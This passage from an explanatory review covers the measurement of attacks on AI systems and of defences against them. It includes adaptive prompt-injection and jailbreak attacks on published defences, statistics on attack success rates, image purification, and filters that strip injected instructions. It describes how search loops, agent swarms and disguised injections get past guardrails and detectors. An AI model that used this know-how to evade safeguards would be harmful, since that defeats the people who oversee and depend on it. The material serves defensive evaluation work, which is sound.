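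The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so an error in how it identifies harmful content could affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues claim to have cut weeks of work to hours, but they did not time a human team on the same task, and they acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

Oathout and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, automated the judging but had people write the prompts. In September 2026 they put 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. The worst performer, a model with public parameters, gave usable offensive answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up, so the 44% is not comparable with the 59.5% from Dreadnode's test, which allowed repeated trials. Srivastava and colleagues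 add that prompts must suit the application. A banking chatbot's score on unrelated questions may reveal little about its security.

Both experiments measured what a model would write for a malicious user. They did not include a planted document, an innocent employee or an email tool, so their results do not predict how often the company assistant would leak data. Automation could still help test the assistant by producing hundreds of variations on the employee's question and the planted document, with the marker as an objective test of success.

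### How realistic should the attacker be?

Much academic work on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can compute gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise it, most research concerns sophisticated attacks, while real attackers tend to use much simpler ones. The evidence includes the phishing study described earlier and Microsoft's experience that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than strings produced by optimisation. Gradient methods also require a lot of computation and usually need white-box access.

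A blue team that spends its annual budget defending against projected gradient descent may leave the supplier portal unsecured. Sinha and colleagues report a similar complaint that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search.

Defenders test against the worst case to find weaknesses before attackers do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give their red teams advantages because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers can. The red team might know every defence in detail, or attack a version with looser safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also keep the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

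Past behaviour is also a limited guide to what attackers will do next. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that real attackers seldom use resource-intensive methods because most models are currently easy to jailbreak. If defenders block the easy methods, some attackers will presumably switch to the resource-intensive ones. The phishing sample was also limited to pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

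The two kinds of test measure different things, and a team can run both as long as it reports them separately. In the example, the first 100 attempts would simulate an outsider who knows only what the company has published. The next 100 would simulate an attacker who has a copy of the filter and knows which recipients the email check allows. If the success rate rises from 2% to 40%, the defence depends heavily on secrecy, and the company needs to know that before an employee leaves or a document leaks. Sinha and colleagues also allow for speculative attackers, if the team states its assumptions and keeps to them.

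### Testing the model and neglecting the system

A test with a realistic attacker can still examine too little of the system. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models interact with users and other software. Sinha and colleagues found a similar gap in published research, using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or planning before the test. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to companies' private practice, and Microsoft's team, for example, does test whole systems.

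A model-only test of the company assistant can mislead in either direction. Testers who pasted the planted text straight into the model's input would find that it followed the instructions half the time, as in the invented figures above. They would not learn that a stranger can put text into the index, or that the attack does little harm if the assistant can write only to colleagues and can't display outside images. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding the right controls, and that individually safe components can be unsafe when combined.

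Majumdar and colleagues would start even earlier, before anyone builds the system. They divide the system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want a red team to challenge the plans at each one. At inception, the red team might ask whether the assistant needs to email outsiders at all. If it doesn't, the company can leave that ability out, which closes the route in step 7 without a filter or retraining.

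## What it means for a defence to work

Removing a tool closes the attack route through it, but most defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. A team that adopts such a defence needs to know how much less likely, and what it gives up in return.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | What the team counts | Why the attacker matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts, or goals, on which the attack succeeds | Access, knowledge and number of tries all change the rate |
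| Loss of ordinary performance | Legitimate tasks completed with and without the defence | An attack in progress can disrupt the tasks too |
| False alarms | Harmless inputs that the defence blocks | Catching better-disguised attacks usually takes a stricter filter |
| Cost | The defender's computing, delay and staff time; the attacker's queries and computing | A defence may be expensive for one attacker to beat and cheap for another |

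A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a defence works well, since a filter that blocks every message has a rate of zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, software that checks each action an agent attempts against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard prompt injection from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the share of users' tasks that the agent, a small open model, completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

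False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose the company's supplier portal receives 10,000 files a month, 10 of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff will see 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An attacker who knows this could upload odd but harmless files until somebody loosens the filter.

In conventional computer security, the "work factor" is the amount of computation needed to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the forbidden requests. Moving from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family raised this count 20-fold for a gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold for ready-made jailbreak templates. The templates still worked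 on 94% of requests within ten queries. A defender who tested only the gradient attack would greatly overestimate the larger model's resistance to jailbreaks.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate, like the survival rate in a medical trial, as an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity.

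Reported success rates for different attacks often don't measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request, while the other had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, with randomness set very high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

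*Fair ASR* (2026) gives every jailbreak method the same number of calls to the target and finds that the methods' ranking also depends on that number. Simple random changes to a prompt remain competitive with elaborate methods.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded adds its own errors. If the true rate is α, the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, the measured rate will on average be

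tα + f(1 − α).

Two systems that both fail half the time can have different measured failure rates, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge flags 90% of real failures on the first system (t = 0.90) and wrongly flags 30% of the other cases (f = 0.30), the measured rate is 60%. If t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second system, the measured rate is 46%, which makes that system look clearly safer than the first.

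### How many trials are enough?

In the earlier example, the attack on the company assistant succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 27%. If a repair brings the count down to 9 in another 100 attempts, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A hundred attempts are enough to detect a large improvement but too few to confirm that a repair has halved the risk.

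What if no attack succeeds at all? If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A defence that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. After a perfect score on 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is therefore about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a team that wants to bring it down to 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

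An attacker can make use of that 1%. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A defence could block all 300 attacks in a test and still have a nearly two-in-three chance of failing at least once against an attacker who tries 100 times.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely quite true. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which an automated attacker tried to hijack during coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have reached 99% by the hundredth. A likely reason for the gap is that some goals are much harder than others. In the extreme case, an average of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed on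 one goal in a hundred and never on the rest, so extra attempts would not help the attacker. Teams should therefore report results for each goal as well as the average.

The choice of trials also limits what the first calculation shows. Three hundred runs of the same prompt bound the success rate of that prompt alone, and 300 prompts from a public collection bound the success rate of attacks like those in the collection. An attacker who studies the defence will write different prompts, which neither bound covers.

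### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set consists of attacks written before the defence existed. It takes little effort to run and lets a team compare two versions of a system on identical inputs. An adaptive attack is designed to get round the specific defence being tested. Researchers working on image classifiers learned how much this difference matters well before language models became common.

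Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient, for instance by passing each image through a cleaning step g that has no meaningful derivative. But a cleaning step is supposed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can run the step as normal and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that it did nothing:

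∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x).

When a defence altered the image at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They completely defeated six of the seven defences that hid gradients, cutting accuracy to 9% or less, and partly defeated the seventh. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used a form of adversarial training.

By 2020 almost everyone who proposed a defence also ran an adaptive attack against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, using only known techniques. The people who proposed these defences had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Running an "adaptive attack" is therefore a weak assurance unless the testers explain how they fitted it to the defence. Testers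 also have a harder task than the attacker, who needs only one method that works.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that work on language models largely repeated the mistake. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using whatever method seemed most likely to work against each. Attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero.

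Their four kinds of attack all follow the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the promising candidates and use them to propose better ones.

- **Gradient methods** use the model's parameters to choose replacement words. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The attacker had five rounds per session to revise its text, and 32 sessions for each sample.
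- **Search** has a language model rewrite earlier attempts while a second model grades them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
- **Human red teaming** took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | Number | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | 3 | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
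| Training the model on attacks | 3 | 2% for the one tested on agents | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | 4 | 0% to 28% | 71% to 94% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | 2 | 0% to 23% for the one tested on agents | 95% for the same defence, once the attacker knew its design |

The figures for filters are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rows come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences.

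A fixed test can fail to measure whether a defence works. The standard attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini even when the model had no added defence, so any defence would have earned a perfect score. The search attack broke the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A defence that can be bypassed can still help, as two of the defences lowered that rate to just under 50%. Part of the difference may be luck, since separate runs of the search vary a great deal.

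Human attackers did best, with at least one participant succeeding in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people had independent tries and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge only 0.4% worked, but that was enough to break the defence. The 0.4% success rate is more relevant to a company that expects a single casual attacker, and the group's combined success is more relevant to one whose product is open to the whole internet.

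Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. They also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have been certain to fail against these in most of the scenarios they chose, although such defences suit only some tasks. The twelve failures therefore provide little evidence about controls that do not depend on the model's judgement.

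### Later tests

Other researchers have since found the same weakness, though not always on the same scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by only 11.5 percentage points. Attack success reached 50% against some defences that had done best on fixed tests. The much larger jumps in the 2025 results may be partly due to stronger attackers as well as weaker defences.

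Controls outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the trials had been independent, this result would put the true leak rate below about 0.02%. They were not independent, and keeping a known secret out of an answer is a narrow task, but the difference between the two kinds of defence is still large.

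Attacks on Progent also rarely succeeded when Narisetty and colleagues disguised the malicious action as a routine, authorised step. The success rate was 2.6%, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suggest that the milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, so the low rate could be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

The most recent test shows that models have improved greatly, but also that the result depends heavily on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that human red teaming is now close to its limit against some models. Attacks collected in a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then set 16 cooperating agents to attack several models,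 with a total of 320 queries per scenario. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target perform a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the target could not rely on recognising harm to resist the attack.

With the weaker Gemini Flash models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 queries. When Argon itself was the attacker, resistance fell to 87% after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. Three leading models with public parameters resisted in only 1% of scenarios. Someone who tested Argon against the Flash models alone could have accurately reported an attack success rate of zero. The tests measured only the model, with the defences that Google runs outside it switched off.

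### Is there always a prompt that works?

Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's taxonomy, argues that no finite set of guardrails can be enough. If so, repeated failures are not just a sign that nobody has yet found the right ones. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The paper's final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

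1. An organisation has a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. Its guardrails are computations, which Vassilev represents as a checker: a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
2. If prompts can be of any length, there are infinitely many unacceptable ones. Anyone who claimed to have the longest could make a longer one by adding a harmless opening sentence.
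3. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some unacceptable prompt. Then a short program could go through all such prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, the program needs to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits.
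5. For large n, this program is far shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length.

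The conclusion goes further than the proof. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful, and it can recognise a forbidden request without knowing the shortest program that would print it. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses everything is a counterexample to the conclusion, because no prompt can evade it. To rule out such cases, the theorem would have to require the system to remain useful, and it has no such requirement.

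The conclusion may still be right about useful systems. Vassilev also argues informally that people can express the same intent in endlessly many ways, through metaphor, role-play or a gradual change of subject, while any set of rules is finite. The experiments above fit that argument well, and they are better grounds than the theorem for expecting a determined attacker to find a way past a defence.

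### The cost of finding it

Even if a successful prompt always exists, finding it may take an attacker a long time. People rely on 128-bit encryption even though every message has a key that opens it, because nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Vassilev accepts this point, noting that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he describes the aim as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford.

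Language-model defences are nowhere near that position. When the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Gemini 4 Argon is harder to break, but the agents that broke it used only 320 queries per scenario. Attacks can also become easier without any change to the defence, since Argon resisted weaker attacking models but a stronger one broke it.

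Vassilev recommends constant red teaming to find new prompts before attackers do, continual updates to block them, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. These preparations are useful whether or not the theorem supports his conclusion, because they do not depend on predicting the attack. The case for updates is less certain. Vassilev argues that prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, but the next successful prompt may be just as easy to find. A blue team can check by running the same adaptive attacker after each update and recording how many queries it needs for its first success. If that number stays at 40 after each update, the team is blocking individual prompts without making the system harder to attack.

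## Sanitising inputs when a model is in use

Input sanitisation covers three different operations, and each does a different kind of harm when it makes a mistake.

| Operation | Example | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Transform every input | Compress each image or reword each prompt | The model works from a damaged input |
| Detect and block suspect inputs | Score each prompt and refuse those above a threshold | The user gets no answer |
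| Mark or remove instructions in untrusted text | Delete commands from a web page before an agent reads it | The agent loses a sentence it needed |

A team can use all three even with a model that it rents from someone else.

### Why ordinary input validation is not enough

Ordinary software can check its inputs against a grammar, as when a web form rejects a date that contains letters. Databases offer stronger protection through prepared queries. The programmer first sends the command with gaps for the user's values, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives those values. It therefore treats anything in a gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

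A language model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with no such gaps, and its training only makes it more likely to obey some parts than others. A filter can't delete every command, because harmless documents often contain them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that lists someone's tasks for the week. An assistant needs those commands to summarise the email.

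OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on deployed AI systems, describes input validation as a search for anomalies, meaning inputs that are invalid or very unlike the training data. This can catch a corrupted image but not a well-written malicious email, because the email is not anomalous. The guide suggests matching the response to the confidence in the detection, from logging it or raising an alert to trimming the input or stopping the system.

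Grammar still helps with the structure around the text. Tools often return data to an agent in JSON, a format with named fields. Wang and colleagues split this data into its fields, filter each one and put them back together, because filtering the whole block at once can break the format.

### Feature squeezing

For images, a simple transformation is to remove detail that the classifier should not need. Feature squeezing uses this to detect attacks:

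1. Make a simplified copy of the image, for instance by blurring it or reducing 256 brightness levels to 8.
2. Run the classifier on the original and on the copy.
3. Flag the image if the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold.

A team can also skip the comparison and classify only the simplified copy.

Squeezing, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels, does not reliably remove an attack. Eight levels spread over the range from 0 to 255 are about 36 apart. If an attacker brightens a pixel by 8, it still rounds to the same level about 78% of the time and to the next level, 36 higher, the other 22%. The average change is 0.22 × 36, or about 8. In the linear model described earlier, the score would therefore shift on average by as much as it did without the defence. Squeezing can still help, because deep networks may react differently to a few large changes than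 to many small ones.

### Diffusion purification

A more ambitious transformation rebuilds the image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step.

1. DiffPure adds random noise z to the attacked image xₐ, giving √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
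2. The diffusion model removes the noise in small steps and fills in detail from what it has learned about ordinary images.
3. An unmodified classifier labels the result.

The noise must be strong enough to hide the attacker's pattern but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. They also derive a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one, and this limit grows with the noise.

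DiffPure did well in its first tests, which used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. Its robust accuracy was 70.64%, against 65.24% for the best comparable classifier that used adversarial training without extra data. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.02%. DiffPure also handled attacks that the adversarial training had not covered better than the trained classifiers did. When the attacker bent the image slightly instead of changing pixel values, DiffPure kept 55.0% robust accuracy, while a classifier trained on pixel changes kept 4.8%.

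In one of their own comparisons, replacing the random denoising with a deterministic version reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. This hinted at a problem, because much of the protection seemed to come from the attacker's inability to predict the noise.

### What stronger tests left of the first results

To attack a purifier properly, an attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Many testers instead used the shortcut described in the previous section and treated the cleaning step as if it did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works on JPEG compression but not on diffusion. Compression barely changes an image, but a diffusion purifier makes larger changes even to clean images, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient. Lee and Kim (2023) noted in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based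 Adversarial Purification* that most people who proposed purifiers nonetheless treated the shortcut as the strongest available attack.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows their random choices. It concludes that purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks and can't remove the attacker's changes.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then corrected errors in earlier testers' gradient calculations and changed what counted as a successful attack. Earlier tests usually purified the final image once, but an attacker may be able to submit it several times and needs only one success.

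| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test by Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| Corrected gradients, one purified copy | 48.05% |
| Corrected gradients, attack succeeds if any of ten copies fools the classifier | 17.19% |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote over ten copies | 39.45% |
| Smooth changes across the image, majority vote over 128 copies | 3.13% |

The last three rows use a larger classifier than the first. For the smooth changes in the last row, Kassis and colleagues limited how different the image looked, not how much each pixel changed. The 3.13% therefore shows that an attacker who ignores the 8-level limit can defeat DiffPure with changes that people are unlikely to notice, but not that DiffPure fails so badly against the original threat. The same kind of attack cut an adversarially trained classifier to 0.78%.

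MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, did even worse when retested. Its reported robust accuracy was over 92%, but the original test left out part of the gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included it, they measured 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when a single failed copy counted as a failure.

Newer methods adjust the image repeatedly instead of adding and removing noise once. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports 88.57% robust accuracy for one version of its purifier, against 51.25% for DiffPure, under an attack that approximated the gradient. When tested with a more complete gradient and AutoAttack on 128 images, a closely related version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. A third version, which also learns what attacks look like, kept 87.50%. It kept 90.10% against smooth changes, though that test used only 64 images.

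These results are better than DiffPure's, but the defence's inventors ran all the attacks. The choice of test suite can also distort results, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

### Purifying what an agent sees

Purifying inputs is harder for agents that read screens than for models that label small pictures. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to choose a named product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 levels per pixel, which a person could see but which left the product recognisable. The attacker knew the agent's model, and in the second test also knew the defence.

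| Purifier | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Robust accuracy, defence unknown to attacker | Robust accuracy, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Fast diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The squeezing step described above, which reduces the image to 3 bits per colour, kept 36.7% when the attacker did not know about it. JPEG lost most of its benefit once the attacker accounted for it. The diffusion purifier held up much better, but its 57.5% comes from only 60 pages, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, and a stronger attack might lower it.

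The purifier also has to preserve small text. Older versions shrink each image to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Processing the full-size image in tiles reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but the agent had to vote over 20 purified copies. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so a photograph would take about 28 seconds if the copies were made one after another. Averaging the scores from only four copies is faster, but the loss was 10.8 points.

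Lin and colleagues found that purifying only the suspicious parts of a page didn't help, because the agent's decision, the attack and the damage from purification all centred on the same product photo.

### Catching text that looks wrong

Gradient attacks on language models often produce strings that no person would write. A perplexity filter looks for them by measuring how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

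exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000.

An attacker can hide a short strange string from a perplexity filter by putting it in a long normal prompt. If the scoring model gives 480 ordinary tokens a probability of 1 in 20 each and 20 strange tokens a probability of 1 in 5,000 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 25, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens alone. A filter can check short stretches of text separately, but then it may also flag product codes, program code or a language that the scoring model knows poorly. Checking shorter stretches doesn't help against role-play or a polite request in a document, since both can be fluent.

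Paraphrasing, the text equivalent of purification, uses a second model to rewrite each prompt before the main model reads it. An optimised string depends on exact tokens, so rewording is likely to break it. But a jailbreak that works through its meaning may survive a faithful paraphrase, and an unfaithful paraphrase changes what the user asked for. Paraphrasing is also a poor choice when the exact wording matters, as in contracts and code.

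Attackers can paraphrase too. In the talk *Guardrails Gone Wild*, Chamorro, head of security at the cloud company Together AI, points out that synonyms and rewording defeat lists of banned words, and suggests comparing meanings instead. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the filter blocks a prompt whose embedding is too similar to that of a known attack. Chamorro's example uses a similarity threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches looser paraphrases but also blocks more innocent prompts, such as a student's question about how prompt injection works.

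### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the supplier-portal example, false alarms outnumbered real ones by about 11 to 1, and the ratio worsens as attacks become rarer. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. The result is

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 attacks caught
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

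Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 336 hours to find the 95 attacks, and five others would go undetected. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly 1 in 10,500 harmless inputs.

A stricter alarm threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually misses more attacks. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, an account of the filters Cisco runs for its customers, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a practical limit on detection. A filter's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts can therefore be a very misleading guide to how it will perform in service.

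False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many inputs for each task. If an agent reads 20 harmless tool outputs per task and a detector wrongly blocks each one with an independent probability of 1%, the detector will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). Deleting a suspicious sentence and letting the agent continue does less damage than stopping the task.

### Finding instructions in untrusted text

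PromptGuard is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a text is an attack. DataSentinel instead uses a model deliberately made easy to mislead. It gives the model an instruction to repeat a code, followed by the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the code, something in the text has probably interfered with the instruction, so the filter raises an alarm.

Marking leaves the text in place but labels the untrusted part for the model. Hines and colleagues proposed Spotlighting in 2024, and its simplest version puts special delimiters around the untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) instead numbers the lines of the input and has the model state which instruction each part of its answer responds to. Ordinary code can then remove any part that doesn't respond to the user's own instruction.

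Both methods rely on the model to respect or correctly report the boundary, so they provide weaker separation than a prepared database query. Removal deletes the injected instruction before the text reaches the main model. PromptArmor uses a language model to detect and quote any injection in a text, then deletes the quoted passage.

DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, uses a dedicated model with 8 billion parameters that reads both the user's request and the untrusted text, then reproduces the text without the injected instructions. The researchers took about 19,000 ordinary pairs of instruction and data, inserted instructions from other pairs into the data at varying positions, and trained the model to output the original data. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for a text after deleting an injection, so the researchers added examples that stop abruptly to teach the filter not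 to complete them. Because the filter writes out the whole text, a long document takes more computation than a short one, even if it is harmless.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) is based on the security principle that data should not contain executable instructions. Its model labels the tokens that belong to instructions to an AI system, and the filter deletes them whether or not they are malicious. Instructions to people are left in place. The model has only 279 million parameters and cannot follow instructions, so an attacker can't order it to let the text through. DataFilter lacks this protection because it started as an instruction-following model.

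### How well removal works

Wang and colleagues compared several of these defences on GPT-4o. They used AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks described earlier, and InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 cases in which a tool's output contains instructions for an agent to take a harmful action. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | AgentDojo, injection posing as an important message | InjecAgent, plain injection | InjecAgent, injection with a stock override phrase |
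|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 34.4% | 38.6% |
| PromptGuard (detection) | 25.9% | 33.8% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel (detection) | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters (marking) | 32.1% | 31.8% | 22.7% |
| PromptArmor (removal) | 2.5% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| DataFilter (removal) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every injection that used the stock phrase and almost none that left it out, although the harmful instruction was the same. It seems to have been responding to the phrase rather than the instruction. A red team that tested only injections with the phrase would have reported that PromptGuard was nearly perfect at detecting them.

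The spotlighting delimiters tested here cut attack success from 42.2% to 32.1%, a much smaller fall than the usually quoted one from over 50% to under 2%, which Das and colleagues cite from the original work by Hines and colleagues. The two tests used different set-ups, so the larger reduction may not carry over to a new agent.

DataFilter reduced usefulness by an average of 1.0% across two benchmarks, compared with 4.1% for PromptArmor. Das and colleagues found a similar advantage for removal over blocking. In their AgentDojo test, a detector that stopped the agent at each alarm cut attack success on GPT-4o to zero, but the agent completed only 7% of ordinary tasks, down from 69%. The stronger version of CommandSans, their removal method, cut attack success from 34.67% to 3.48%, and the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks.

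The apparent improvement from 69% to 77% is weak evidence of a real gain, because it amounts to only eight of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o's results vary between runs. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, CommandSans lowered attack success from 4.95% to 0.74%, while the agent completed four fewer tasks.

Das and colleagues also trained a similar model to recognise only malicious injections instead of all instructions to AI systems. With this version, 21.92% of attacks succeeded, which supports their decision not to train the filter to classify intent.

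### Are the benchmarks too easy?

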